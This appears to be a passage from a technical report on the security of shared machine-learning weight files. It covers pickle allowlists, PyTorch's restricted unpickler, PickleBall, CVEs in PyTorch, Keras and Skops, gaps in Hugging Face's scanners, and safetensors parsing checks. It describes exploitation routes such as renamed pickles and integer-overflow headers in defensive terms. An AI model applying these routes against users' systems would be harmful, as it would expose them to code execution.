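An allowlist can be safe without being complete. If it omits a harmless function, some legitimate files fail to load, but the computer is not harmed. Some omissions are unavoidable because developers keep defining new types for their own models. Maintainers can add names when users complain, but each addition needs careful review because a function that is harmless in one program may be useful to an attacker who chooses its arguments. A list long enough to accept every legitimate file from every library would offer little protection.

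Qin and colleagues describe Fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits, as an allowlist scanner, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, as a mix of allowlist and denylist. An allowlist scanner should miss fewer attacks than a denylist scanner, but it will also raise more false alarms about unusual, harmless files.

### PyTorch's `weights_only` setting

Setting `weights_only=True` in a call to `torch.load` turns on PyTorch's restricted unpickler. The setting has existed since version 1.13. When PyTorch's developers made it the default in version 2.6, they warned that the change would break some existing code.

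The setting permits the functions that rebuild ordinary tensors, basic values such as numbers and strings, and a few other types. PyTorch's source code lists `OrderedDict`, a dictionary that keeps its entries in order, among these. According to PyTorch's documentation, the unpickler also imports nothing while it reads a file, so a pickle cannot run a module's code merely by naming the module.

A typical LoRA fits within these limits, since it is only a dictionary of named tensors. In announcing the new default, mikaylagawarecki expected such files to load as before. Whole models saved as Python objects would fail, and files containing NumPy arrays or special kinds of tensor would load only after the user extended the allowlist. Adapter users therefore lose very little by keeping the setting on. If a supposed LoRA file fails to load because it names some other function, rejecting the file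 is better than relaxing the setting.

When a load fails in this way, the error message lists two solutions, both only for files from a trusted source. The user can turn the restriction off or add the rejected function to the allowlist. Turning it off takes a few keystrokes and permits everything. Adding a function is much safer, but the user has to work out what an attacker could make that function do by choosing its arguments. PyTorch can list the unfamiliar names in a checkpoint without loading it, but the list may omit types that the pickle creates during loading.

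An operator who runs other people's software may not be able to check every call to `torch.load`. Setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` to 1 applies the weights-only restriction to all of them, including calls that pass `weights_only=False`. A hosted service that has to accept pickle adapters has good reason to set it.

### Which models the restricted unpickler rejects

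Kellas and colleagues found pickles in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025, in the last of ten counts over about two years. That count covered 16,661 repositories and identified formats by file extension. Repositories that offered only pickles still had more than 400 million downloads a month. They included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Kellas and colleagues also measured how many pickles the restricted unpickler would reject.

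They then took the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories and listed the functions in each pickle without loading it. The download or analysis failed for 74 repositories, leaving 1,426. Of these, 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that PyTorch's default allowlist would reject. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

Only 36 functions and types caused all of these rejections, and many came from major libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. PyTorch's developers could make many of the files loadable by adding a few of them to the allowlist, if a review found them safe. The 15.4% figure is for models of all kinds. It is probably lower for adapters, which seldom contain anything except tensors.

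One of the rejected models, `ner-english-fast`, finds names of people and places in English text and has had more than a million downloads. It belongs to the library flair, whose models use types that are not on PyTorch's allowlist, so flair's developers turned the restriction off in their loading function. Anyone who loads the model with that function depends on Hugging Face's scanner, which marks some of the model's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues examined the model's instructions and flair's source code and established that the model was harmless. Few users would do this for every download, and those who see a warning on a popular, harmless model may well ignore the next warning.

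### How PickleBall builds an allowlist for each library

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall for files like these. Instead of using one allowlist for everything, it creates a separate list for each library from that library's source code. This works because users normally know which library a model is for, and a harmless file should need only the functions that rebuild that library's models. PickleBall works as follows:

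1. It starts with the class that defines the library's models.
2. If the class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall permits the function that the method returns, and adds the types of its arguments to a queue for analysis.
3. If not, it permits the class itself and adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
4. It repeats this for every class in the queue until none remain.

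The result is two lists, one of names that a pickle may import and a shorter one of functions it may call. A modified pickle loader enforces both. If a file imports something forbidden, the loader substitutes a harmless placeholder and continues. It raises an error only if the file or the program later tries to use the placeholder. Many models contain unused information left over from training, and the placeholders let them load anyway.

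The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per library, and its result can be reused until the library changes. Enforcing the lists slowed loading by a median of 1.75%. But the lists are much longer than the models require. PickleBall permitted 1,186 imports and 62 calls for the flair library, whereas the test models used 34 and 6. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to cause harm. They knew of no such attack, but nobody has shown that one is impossible.

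### The test on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models

Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with PyTorch's restricted unpickler and two scanners that use denylists, ModelScan and ModelTracer. ModelScan searches a file for denylisted functions without loading it, while ModelTracer loads the file and monitors what happens. They tested the tools on harmless models from 16 libraries and on malicious models, 82 of which other researchers' scanners had found on Hugging Face and two of which they made themselves.

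| Tool | Malicious models caught, out of 84 | Harmless models accepted, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 (89.3%) | 236 (93.7%) |
| ModelTracer | 44 (52.4%) | 252 (100%) |
| PyTorch's restricted unpickler | 84 (100%) | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | 84 (100%) | 201 (79.8%) |

These results match the general argument about lists, since both scanners missed malicious files and both allowlist loaders rejected harmless ones. Five of the nine models that ModelScan missed called functions not on its denylist. Kellas and colleagues report ModelScan's false alarms inconsistently, with none in one passage but 16 in the results table and another passage.

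The scanners might do worse in practice. An earlier scan had found nearly all the malicious models in the test, so the sample leaves out attacks that no scanner has detected. For the same reason, the loaders' perfect score on 84 models does not prove that they would stop every attack.

PyTorch's restricted unpickler probably does better in practice than in the table, because the researchers deliberately chose libraries that define their own types. All 95 models it rejected came from flair, the audio library PyAnnote and two versions of the image-recognition library YOLO. PickleBall loaded 46 of those 95. It failed on most of the YOLO models, largely because their files refer to parts of the library by inconsistent names. For the other twelve libraries, PyTorch's unpickler loaded all 157 models and PickleBall loaded 155.

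PickleBall is therefore most useful for models with unusual types. It needs some preparation, and Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before they could analyse them. Someone loading a LoRA made of ordinary tensors gains nothing from using it instead of PyTorch's own safe-loading setting.

### Flaws beneath the allowlist

PyTorch's restricted unpickler caught every malicious model in that test, but researchers have since found ways to attack the unpickler itself. OSV's *PyTorch* (April 2025) describes CVE-2025-32434, a flaw that let a malicious file run commands even with `weights_only=True`. OSV rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. The flaw affected versions 2.5.1 and earlier, and PyTorch's developers fixed it in 2.6.0.

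The person who found the flaw pointed out in OSV's *PyTorch* advisory that PyTorch's own documentation had treated the setting as safe. Many people had turned it on because they knew unrestricted loading was dangerous. The flaw also weakened the protection in PEFT, which had adopted restricted loading before PyTorch 2.6 but still depended on the user's installed version of PyTorch.

CVE-2026-24747, made public in January 2026, is a memory corruption vulnerability, meaning that a program can write data into a part of its memory meant for something else. An attacker who chooses that data carefully can sometimes change what the program does next and run their own code. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) gives two causes. The unpickler applied an instruction for filling dictionaries to objects that were not dictionaries, and it accepted files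 whose stated number of elements did not match their data.

OSV rates this flaw at 8.8 out of 10, and PyTorch's developers fixed it in version 2.10.0. According to Positive Technologies' *CVE-2026-24747*, the flaw threatens any service that lets customers upload and run PyTorch models, even if the operator has taken other security measures. PyTorch 2.6 stops the attack demonstrated on ms-swift, but anyone who loads pickle files from strangers should use version 2.10.0 or later.

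The memory flaw shows why an allowlist of functions does not make the parser safe. The allowlist controls only which functions a file can call. Before any call, the parser interprets instructions, reserves memory and copies data, using lengths and types that the attacker wrote into the file. If the parser does not check these values, an attacker may be able to corrupt memory without naming a forbidden function. A shorter allowlist would not have prevented the flaw, because the mistake was in the parser itself.

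A tensor that loads correctly can still cause problems later. PyTorch's documentation gives the example of a tensor whose values another part of the program uses as positions in memory. If that code does not check the values, it may read or write in the wrong place.

PyTorch's security policy for version 2.6 describes the `weights_only` setting as "secure to our knowledge" but with a much larger attack surface than safetensors.

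### Six flaws in loaders that read JSON

Loaders that read JSON instead of pickle have also had flaws in their protections. In a 2025 paper, Digregorio and colleagues looked for such flaws in Keras and in Skops, a Hugging Face library for sharing scikit-learn models. Both describe models in JSON, and their developers presented them as secure ways to share complete models. Keras has a `safe_mode` setting that is on by default. Skops gives users a list of the unfamiliar types in a file and loads the file only if they approve those types.

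Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of both libraries and found six flaws that each let a malicious model run an attacker's code during loading. One was the Keras flaw in which a JSON file could name an unrelated Python function.

| Library and flaw | Cause | What the developers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | Keras called functions named in the file without checking that they belonged in a model | Version 3.9 limits imports to trusted modules |
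| Keras, CVE-2025-9906 | The trusted modules included internal functions that an attacker could misuse | Keras checks the type of each imported object and blocks several internal functions |
| Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | Keras ignored `safe_mode` for an older file format and gave no warning | Version 3.11.3 applies the setting to that format too |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54413 | Skops checked an object's type but not which part of the object the file used | Version 0.12.0 checks both |
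| Skops, CVE-2025-54412 | The name that Skops checked could differ from the function it called | Version 0.12.0 prevents the mismatch |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54886 | One function loaded files in other formats as pickles and gave no warning | Version 0.13.0 requires the user's permission |

Four of the six flaws lay in how the library turned names into Python objects. The second Keras flaw also shows that a good allowlist is hard to write. After the first report, Keras's developers limited imports to a few trusted modules, mainly their own, but some functions in those modules were dangerous when an attacker chose how to use them.

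The other two flaws came from support for older formats. A user could turn on `safe_mode`, load an old file and get no protection.

Google's security team at first declined to treat the ignored `safe_mode` setting as a security flaw, telling Digregorio and colleagues, "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." Keras's own developers disagreed and fixed the flaw. But the fix protects only people who install it, and Keras versions from 2023 were still getting more downloads than most newer versions.

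Before this study, there were no public reports of flaws in `safe_mode` and only one for Skops. The libraries therefore looked more secure than they were, perhaps because few people had examined them closely.

### What Hugging Face's scanners found

Hugging Face scans every file that users upload. It runs ClamAV, a general antivirus program that does not detect pickle attacks, and a pickle scanner that shows a file's imports on the website and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that this is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports as well as it can. It has also added scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Each file's label shows the most severe result from the four scanners.

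With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded an undisguised file for each of the six flaws they had found, several weeks after the flaws became public. They added another malicious Keras file and four harmless ones for comparison. Hugging Face labelled four of the seven malicious files "Unsafe" and two, both in the Skops format, "Safe". The seventh never received a label because a scanner did not finish.

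None of the four scanners supported Skops files. For these two uploads, the pickle scanner returned "not a pickle", JFrog's returned "not a model", and the other two reported no issue. Hugging Face combined these results into a "Safe" label, although no scanner had examined the files for the kind of attack they contained. A label such as "not supported" would have been accurate and warned users to be careful.

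Two of the four harmless files were labeled "Unsafe". Both contained a Lambda layer, a Keras feature that can hold custom code, but in these files the layer did nothing. Because the final label is the most severe result from any scanner, one good scanner can catch a malicious file that the others miss, but a false alarm from any scanner also becomes the final label. Eleven files are too few to estimate how often either kind of error occurs, and the companies may have improved their scanners since the test.

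Qin and colleagues also found gaps in coverage, collecting 685 pickle-based models for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result. They inspected these by hand, along with 21 models that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and found no malicious behaviour in any of the 706. The missing results did no harm in this sample, but users should treat a file without a result as unscanned.

### How a "safe" setting affects users

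Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning, without telling them the study was about security. Of the 62 who completed the survey, 53 had loaded or shared models, and the results cover only those. Participants saw short programs that load a shared model and rated, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would feel running each one.

Turning on Keras's `safe_mode` raised the average rating from 4.5 to 7.8 and reduced the number of people worried about arbitrary code execution from 44 to 8. Four of those eight were cybersecurity specialists, although only nine of the 53 respondents were specialists. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting had a smaller effect, raising the average from 5.9 to 7.0 and reducing the number of worried people from 28 to 13. Of the 53 respondents, 39 said that hubs with built-in scanners would make them more comfortable.

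Both settings block certain attacks, so some increase in comfort was reasonable. But most participants stopped worrying about code execution altogether when `safe_mode` was on, even though the same study had found several ways around it. They also felt more comfortable with `safe_mode` than with `weights_only`, which is far more restrictive.

The names may be one reason, since "safe" implies protection while "weights only" describes what the program will load. Digregorio and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that participants knew they would have to get the model's code separately with `weights_only` and may have seen that as an extra risk. The survey was small and recruited people partly through social media, so its exact figures may not apply to practitioners in general.

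### Scanners as a first filter

Despite these failures, scanning is worth doing. A denylist scanner can check a file without running it, and a hub can scan every upload and warn users before they download anything. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Many of those were probably false alarms, but no team could have examined that many files by hand. Attackers also reuse known methods, which scanners are good at catching.

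Suppose users upload 100,000 pickles, 100 of them malicious, and ModelScan performs as it did in Kellas and colleagues' test. It would catch about 89 of the malicious files and miss about 11. The chance that a file is malicious would fall from 1 in 1,000 before the scan to less than 1 in 8,000 for a file that passed.

The scanner would also flag about 6,300 harmless files, so only about one alarm in 72 would be correct. The true number of false alarms is probably lower, because the test included so many models with unusual types. But the estimate of missed attacks may be too low, especially for attackers who try to evade detection.

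Scanners also miss attacks that do not involve pickle. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows program in GGUF files, which contain no pickle. The "victims" in the title are downloads, and some people who downloaded the models may never have run the hidden program. The attacker completed the attack by changing the repository later, so a scan result is valid only for the version scanned.

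An attack may not involve a weight file. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's discovery of repositories designed to steal passwords and access keys. One contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. In an earlier repository from the same account, the malicious code was in Python files that a user would run by loading the model with `trust_remote_code` turned on. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories on the day the campaign began, and JFrog found no sign of any victims.

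Digregorio and colleagues recommend treating scanners as only a first line of defence. A hosted service can follow this advice by rejecting any pickle that a scanner flags and opening the rest with a current restricted unpickler inside a sandbox. A scanner that loads the file, such as ModelTracer, also has to run in a sandbox, because a malicious call may already have run by the time the scanner flags the file.

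## What safetensors leaves out, and why it is preferred

A safetensors file contains no function calls, so a program can read one without the rules that scanners and restricted unpicklers need to separate a pickle's harmless calls from its dangerous ones. Hugging Face designed the format to replace pickle for sharing weights, and kept it simple enough that a person can write a small file by hand.

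### The layout of a file

The specification in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, the documentation for its software library, divides a file into three parts:

1. Eight bytes give the length of the header as a whole number, with the least significant byte first.
2. The header is JSON text. For each tensor it gives a name, a number type, a shape and the range of bytes that the tensor's numbers occupy.
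3. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves, as raw bytes.

The number type must come from a fixed list of codes, such as `F32` for 32-bit floating-point numbers. Byte ranges count from the start of the data, not the start of the file, and each range's end position is one past its last byte. Together the ranges must cover all the data without gaps.

The header can also include an entry called `__metadata__` for notes, such as the training settings in some image adapters. Each note has a text key and a text value, so lists, numbers and nested JSON are not allowed.

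### A 72-byte file built by hand

Suppose an adapter contains a single tensor called `a`, which holds the 32-bit numbers 1.0 and 2.0. Its header is 54 characters long, and each character takes one byte:

`{"a":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2],"data_offsets":[0,8]}}`

Two spaces of padding bring the header to 56 bytes. Adding eight bytes for the header's length and eight for the two numbers makes the file 72 bytes long. The table shows the raw bytes in hexadecimal.

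| Position in the file | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `38 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | The header is 56 bytes long |
| 8–61 | The 54 characters above | The description of tensor `a` |
| 62–63 | `20 20` | Two spaces of padding |
| 64–67 | `00 00 80 3F` | 1.0 |
| 68–71 | `00 00 00 40` | 2.0 |

A program reading the file takes the header's length from the first eight bytes and parses the next 56 bytes as JSON. It calculates that two four-byte numbers need eight bytes, checks that the range from 0 to 8 is that long, and returns the last eight bytes of the file as the tensor. It never looks up or calls a function named in the file.

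The specification allows padding but does not require it. In version 0.7.0 of the library, Hugging Face's *tensor.rs* always pads the header to a multiple of eight bytes when it writes a file. The numbers then start at a position divisible by eight, which helps programs use them directly from the file. The same code also reads files without padding, so a 70-byte version of the example would be valid. In *model.safetensors file's tensors are all odd aligned causing performance issues*, iankronquist reported a published model whose header was 38,613 bytes long, which is not a multiple of eight. A checker should therefore not reject a file because its header lacks padding.

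The specification also requires the header to begin with `{`, but version 0.7.0 of the library does not enforce this. According to the release notes for version 0.8.0, reproduced in GitHub's *Bump safetensors from 0.7.0 to 0.8.0* (2026), the library deliberately accepts spaces before the bracket because future versions may use them to align the data. A service that enforces the written rule loses little today, but it may have to relax its check later.

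### The argument from limited expressiveness

The security case for safetensors depends on what the format cannot express:

1. To load weights, a program needs only the tensors' names, shapes, number types and numbers.
2. A safetensors file can express only these, plus text notes.
3. A reader that follows the format correctly therefore finds nothing in the file to execute.
4. So an attacker who wants the file to run code during loading has to exploit a bug in the reader.

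Developers can fix such a bug without breaking anyone's files, whereas removing pickle's function calls would break many harmless ones.

The premise about what a program needs is true of a typical LoRA, but a program loading a whole model needs more. Prior Labs' *TabPFN v8.0.4*, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, added support for safetensors and put the architecture's name and the model's settings in the header. As with the JSON in Keras files, this is safe only if the loader uses the name to choose from a fixed list of architectures.

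A safetensors file can hold only text and numbers, but these can encode anything. Someone could store a whole pickle as a tensor of 8-bit numbers, and *onnx-safetensors*, a tool by justinchuby, can embed a complete ONNX model in a safetensors file. The safetensors reader just returns such contents as plain numbers or text. They become dangerous only if another program decodes and executes them, much as the three libraries that Unit 42 examined let a model's metadata trigger code execution. Programs that load adapters should therefore ignore any metadata they do not need and treat the rest as untrusted text.

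The argument also assumes that the code reading the file is correct, which is easier to achieve with a simple format. Hugging Face originally said its library had about 400 lines of code, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older format that Keras and TensorFlow have used for weights. By version 0.7.0, the main source file had nearly 900 lines, counting comments but not tests, which one person can still read in an afternoon. The library is written in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors of the kind found in PyTorch's restricted unpickler. A security audit, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), found no high-severity flaws but did find missing checks. These results apply only to Hugging Face's library, and a program that uses its own safetensors reader may have other bugs.

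### What other formats can express

Several other formats also avoid the worst of pickle, but most can express more than an adapter needs.

| Format | What a file can express | Consequence for someone loading a stranger's file |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Named tensors and text notes | An attack during loading needs a bug in the reader |
| NumPy (`.npy` and `.npz`) | Arrays of numbers, and Python objects stored as pickles | The file can run code if the user permits pickles, which NumPy refuses by default |
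| GGUF | Tensors, model settings, vocabulary and templates for prompts | Loading needs no pickle, but the software interprets much more of the file |
| ONNX | A whole model made of predefined operations | The file determines which operations run, within the limits of that set |
| Keras (`.keras`) | A whole model, including names of Python functions and sometimes custom code | Safety depends on how well Keras restricts those names and that code |

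NumPy files come closest to safetensors, since an ordinary `.npy` file contains little more than a shape, a number type and raw data. But a single option turns pickle loading back on. NumPy's files also don't support bfloat16, a 16-bit number type common in language models. Hugging Face warns that `.npz` archives are vulnerable to zip bombs, small compressed files that expand to fill a computer's memory.

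According to GGML's specification, *GGUF*, a GGUF file contains all the information needed to load a model, and developers can add new kinds of information later. This is convenient for running a complete language model from one file, but for an adapter it mostly gives an attacker more to exploit. ONNX and Keras files describe whole models, so they are not real alternatives for sharing a LoRA.

Hugging Face's *safetensors*, an early description of the format, compares it with other formats and rates each on "flexibility", defined as the ability to store custom code and use it later without extra work. Pickle has this ability, which attackers exploit, and safetensors gives it up. The comparison, which the description calls "very personal and probably biased", is less reliable on safety. It marks TensorFlow's SavedModel format as safe, although SavedModel files contain graphs that TensorFlow's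 developers say users should treat as able to execute arbitrary code.

### Speed and partial loading

Safetensors can also make models faster to load, which may have helped it spread. Because the header gives the position of every tensor, a program can load only the tensors it needs. This is useful when several processors each hold part of a large model. Hugging Face reports that safetensors cut the time to load BLOOM, a very large language model, onto eight graphics processors from ten minutes to 45 seconds.

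The format also loads faster because programs can use numbers directly from the file without first copying them. In Hugging Face's *Load safetensors*, 500 megabytes of image-model weights loaded in 3.5 milliseconds, compared with 173 for PyTorch's format. The whole image-generation program started in 2.0 seconds instead of 2.7, a smaller improvement because loading weights is a small part of the work. Hugging Face adds that users will not notice a difference the first time they load a model. Most adapters are smaller than the weights in that example, so switching formats would save their users little time.

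Compatibility probably matters more to people who share adapters. The same safetensors file works with PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX, PaddlePaddle and NumPy. The projects listed in Hugging Face's *Safetensors* documentation include CivitAI, ComfyUI and Stable-Diffusion-WebUI, so someone who shares an image adapter as safetensors can reach most of the likely audience with one file.

### What users give up

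The main drawback of safetensors is that it does not store a program's whole state. Someone who wants to resume an interrupted training run needs more than the weights. They also need the optimiser state, which records how the training method was adjusting each weight, and items such as the current step and the state of the random-number generator. Much of this consists of tensors, which a developer could name and save as safetensors, but the format has no standard way to describe how the pieces fit together and cannot store arbitrary Python objects. Many training programs therefore still use pickle for these checkpoints. Someone who only wants to use a finished adapter needs none of this extra information.

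Like any weights-only format, safetensors also leaves out the model's architecture and any custom layers, which matters mainly for adapters that depend on unusual code.

Some drawbacks are technical. mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* criticises safetensors for putting the header at the front of the file. A program has to know the size of every tensor before it can write the header, which is awkward if it produces the tensors one at a time. Safetensors also still lacks a version number and a signature (a fixed series of bytes at the start of the file that identifies the format), although Dahlgren and colleagues recommended adding both.

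### Adoption and governance in 2026

After the 2023 audit, the AI organisations Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI announced that they planned to make safetensors their default format (EleutherAI, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*). Hugging Face now describes it as the default for distributing models on its hub.

Hugging Face no longer owns safetensors. Its *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (April 2026) announced that the trademark, code repository and governance had moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects and includes the PyTorch Foundation. Two Hugging Face employees still lead the daily work, and the file format did not change. The maintainers are working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch may be able to save models as safetensors, which could eventually remove the most common source of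 new pickle files.

The Linux Foundation's press release *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) said the move would minimise "security risks associated with model architectures and execution". This overstates what the format does, because a safetensors file contains no architecture and so cannot protect users from malicious code that comes with an architecture.

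The main libraries now save safetensors by default, but they are less strict about what they load:

- **Transformers**, Hugging Face's library for language and other models, removed the option to save pickles in version 5. alm0stsurely's *The Breaking Change* (2026) describes how this broke the export function of LlamaFactory, a training tool that still passed the old setting. When loading, however, Transformers uses safetensors files only "if they're available", according to Hugging Face's *Loading models*.
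- **Diffusers**, the company's library for image models, has the same preference when loading. Users can insist on safetensors by setting `use_safetensors=True`.
- **PEFT** also saves safetensors by default but still reads `.bin` files.

No detailed count of formats for 2026 seems to exist. Hugging Face's announcement mentions "tens of thousands of models", which is too vague to calculate a share. Kellas and colleagues, whose latest count is from March 2025, found that downloads of pickle models were still rising and expected these models to remain a risk for the next few years.

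Old files are one reason the change has been slow. Hugging Face offers a tool that converts a repository's pickles and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the repository's owner can accept or ignore. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 83.5% of these requests remained unmerged. Many owners have probably stopped maintaining their models. Users can still load the converted file by specifying the pull request's reference as the version, but they should check who opened the request.

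### Enforcing a safetensors-only policy

A program that prefers safetensors but falls back on pickle does not protect users from an attacker who controls the repository, because the attacker can leave out the safetensors file. A safetensors-only policy has to treat a missing safetensors file as an error.

An older version of the adapter loader in Hugging Face's Diffusers library could load a pickle without the user having chosen to. If the `use_safetensors` option was unset, the loader tried safetensors first and fell back on pickle. Setting the option to `True` disabled the fallback.

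Strict settings can be inconvenient. In a forum post called *Can't use safetensors in the tutorial*, a beginner described following an official Diffusers tutorial with `use_safetensors=True` and getting an error that the program could not find safetensors weights. The error disappeared when they removed the setting. The setting had worked as intended, but it looked like the cause of the problem. An error message that explained the risk and suggested a converted copy would give users a better option than turning off the protection.

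Checking the file extension is not enough, since anyone can rename a pickle to end in `.safetensors`. Some loaders have also used the wrong reader. In *Does load_attn_procs work with safetensors?*, Don tried to load a file with that extension through a Diffusers loader and got an "invalid load key" error, which usually comes from Python's pickle loader. Don's file was harmless, but a renamed pickle loaded the same way could have run its commands.

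Safetensors files have no identifying signature, so a program has to recognize them by parsing them. An ordinary pickle or PyTorch archive almost always fails immediately, because its first eight bytes, read as a header length, give an impossibly large number. A file that passes may still be read differently by another program. Dahlgren and colleagues warned that an attacker could make one file valid in two formats. Hugging Face fixed the flaw they found, but it is still safest to let only a safetensors reader open the file.

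A hosted service could enforce the policy as follows:

1. Accept only the files it expects, such as `adapter_model.safetensors` and `adapter_config.json`. If no `.bin` file reaches the server, no library can fall back on one.
2. Open the weight file with a safetensors reader, and reject the upload if the reader reports an error. Never try another format.
3. Pass the resulting tensors to the model software, so that no later program chooses its own reader for the file.
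4. Turn on the strict setting in every library that has one, and force PyTorch's restricted unpickler as a backup.
5. Test the policy with a harmless pickle, first as a `.bin` file and then renamed to `.safetensors`. The service should reject both.

Home users can download only the safetensors file and load it by name with the strict setting on. If an adapter exists only as a pickle, it is usually safest to ask its author for a safetensors copy or look for another adapter.

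## Bounded parsing: what a weight reader must check

A file that holds only data can still harm the program that reads it, because some of its numbers determine how much memory the program reserves and which bytes it copies. In a safetensors file, these numbers are the header's length and each tensor's shape and byte range, and an attacker who makes the file can set them to any value. Bounded parsing means checking every length, count and offset against a limit before using it.

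A service needs both a format that restricts what a file can express and bounded parsing, which limits what the reader does with a malformed file. Parsing a pickle carefully does not stop its function calls, and a safetensors reader without adequate checks may crash or corrupt its own memory. PyTorch's restricted unpickler had such a parsing flaw, CVE-2026-24747, which did not depend on any forbidden function.

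### Checking the whole file before using any of it

The underlying principle comes from language-theoretic security (LANGSEC), the approach behind Bratus and colleagues' argument for simple input formats. One of its slogans is "Full recognition before processing", meaning that a program should establish that its whole input is valid before it acts on any part of it. Many programs instead have a "shotgun parser", with checks scattered among the code that uses the data, so programmers wrongly assume that an earlier step has already checked a value.

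*safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC* describes an out-of-bounds read in an independent safetensors reader written in C. The function that fetches a tensor's data checks only where the data starts. The full checks are in a separate function, and a program that does not call it may read past the end of the data.

Safetensors makes bounded parsing easy because a reader can check the file's entire structure using only the header and the file size, before it reads any weights.

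### The checks in order

A strict reader does the following:

1. It reads the header's length from the first eight bytes. It rejects the file if there are fewer than eight bytes, if the length exceeds a fixed cap, or if the header would extend past the end of the file.
2. It parses the header as strict JSON. It rejects invalid text, repeated keys, missing or unknown fields, and any dimension or offset that is not a whole number of at least zero.
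3. It looks up each tensor's number type in a fixed list and rejects types that are not there.
4. It multiplies the dimensions of each tensor together, and then by the size of one number. It uses checked multiplication, which reports an error if the result is too large to store. It rejects the file if the result differs from the length of the tensor's byte range.
5. It sorts the byte ranges by position. The first must start at 0, each of the others must start where the one before it ends, and the last must end exactly at the end of the file.

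The 72-byte file with the numbers 1.0 and 2.0 passes all five checks. The length field and header take up 8 + 56 = 64 bytes, which fit within the file. The only byte range starts at 0 and is 8 bytes long, the right length for two numbers. Adding those 8 bytes to the first 64 gives 72, the size of the file.

A reader must check the header's length before reserving any memory. The eight-byte length field can hold a number as large as 18 billion billion, and a program that tries to reserve that many bytes will probably crash. Hugging Face's reader caps the header at 100 million bytes, according to its source code in docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs*. Hugging Face lists this cap among the benefits of safetensors, not in the format's rules, and at least one other developer concluded that no official maximum exists. That developer's reader, in docs.rs' *anamnesis 0.4.6*, sets the cap at 100 MiB,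 about 4.9 million bytes higher, so it allows some headers that Hugging Face's reader rejects as too long.

Adapters need much smaller headers. A typical header entry for one tensor in a language-model LoRA takes about 140 bytes. An adapter that changes seven matrices in each of 32 layers has 448 tensors, two per matrix, so its header takes about 63 kilobytes. A one-megabyte cap would be generous for these files, although image adapters with long training records might need more.

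The rule about byte ranges also limits memory use. Without it, an attacker could describe a hundred tensors that all use the same gigabyte, and a program that copied each one would need 100 gigabytes. Hugging Face's tests include a small version of this attack, in which ten tensors share 16 bytes and the reader must reject the file. When ranges cannot overlap, the tensors take no more memory than the size of the file, unless the program converts them to a larger number type.

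### How an enormous tensor can appear empty

Programs usually store sizes as 64-bit whole numbers, which range from 0 to 2^64 − 1. In many programming languages, multiplying past that maximum keeps only the lowest 64 bits of the result and reports no error. The result wraps around to a small number, like a car's mileage counter passing its highest reading.

Suppose a header describes a tensor of 32-bit numbers with a shape of 2^32 by 2^32 and a byte range from 0 to 0. A reader without checked multiplication calculates as follows:

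- Number of elements: 2^32 × 2^32 = 2^64, which wraps to 0.
- Bytes needed: 0 × 4 = 0.
- Bytes in the range: 0 − 0 = 0.

The last two numbers match, so the reader accepts the tensor. The file contains no data for it, although a tensor of that shape would need 2^66 bytes, or about 74 exabytes. If other code later relies on the shape and tries to use the first row, a C or C++ program may read or overwrite memory that belongs to something else, while a Rust program normally stops with an error.

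Checked multiplication catches the overflow at the first step, because 2^64 does not fit in 64 bits. In a language without it, the reader can check that a is no larger than the maximum value divided by b before multiplying positive a and b. Strict limits on shapes also prevent overflow. If a tensor can have at most two dimensions of at most a million each, it has at most 10^12 elements, far too few to overflow 64 bits.

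Hugging Face's reader checks its multiplications for overflow when it validates a file, but not all independent readers do. *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files* reports that safetensors-cpp accepts a file with an overflowing shape that Hugging Face's reader rejects. In version 0.7.0 of Hugging Face's library, one function that builds a tensor from a given shape and data also multiplies without this check. The functions that read files do not call it, so an attacker cannot use it to bypass validation, but a program that passes untrusted shapes to it should check them first.

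### The 2023 audit

Hugging Face's reader did not originally make all of these checks. Two consultants from Trail of Bits reviewed the library from 20 to 24 March 2023. Dahlgren and colleagues reported ten findings, none of high severity, and checked the developers' responses on 26 April.

| Finding | Severity | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The reader did not compare byte ranges with the amount of data in the file | Medium | The reader rejects extra data at the end |
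| Size calculations could overflow | Medium | The reader checks for overflow |
| The library had too few tests with malicious files | Medium | The developers added tests and checks |
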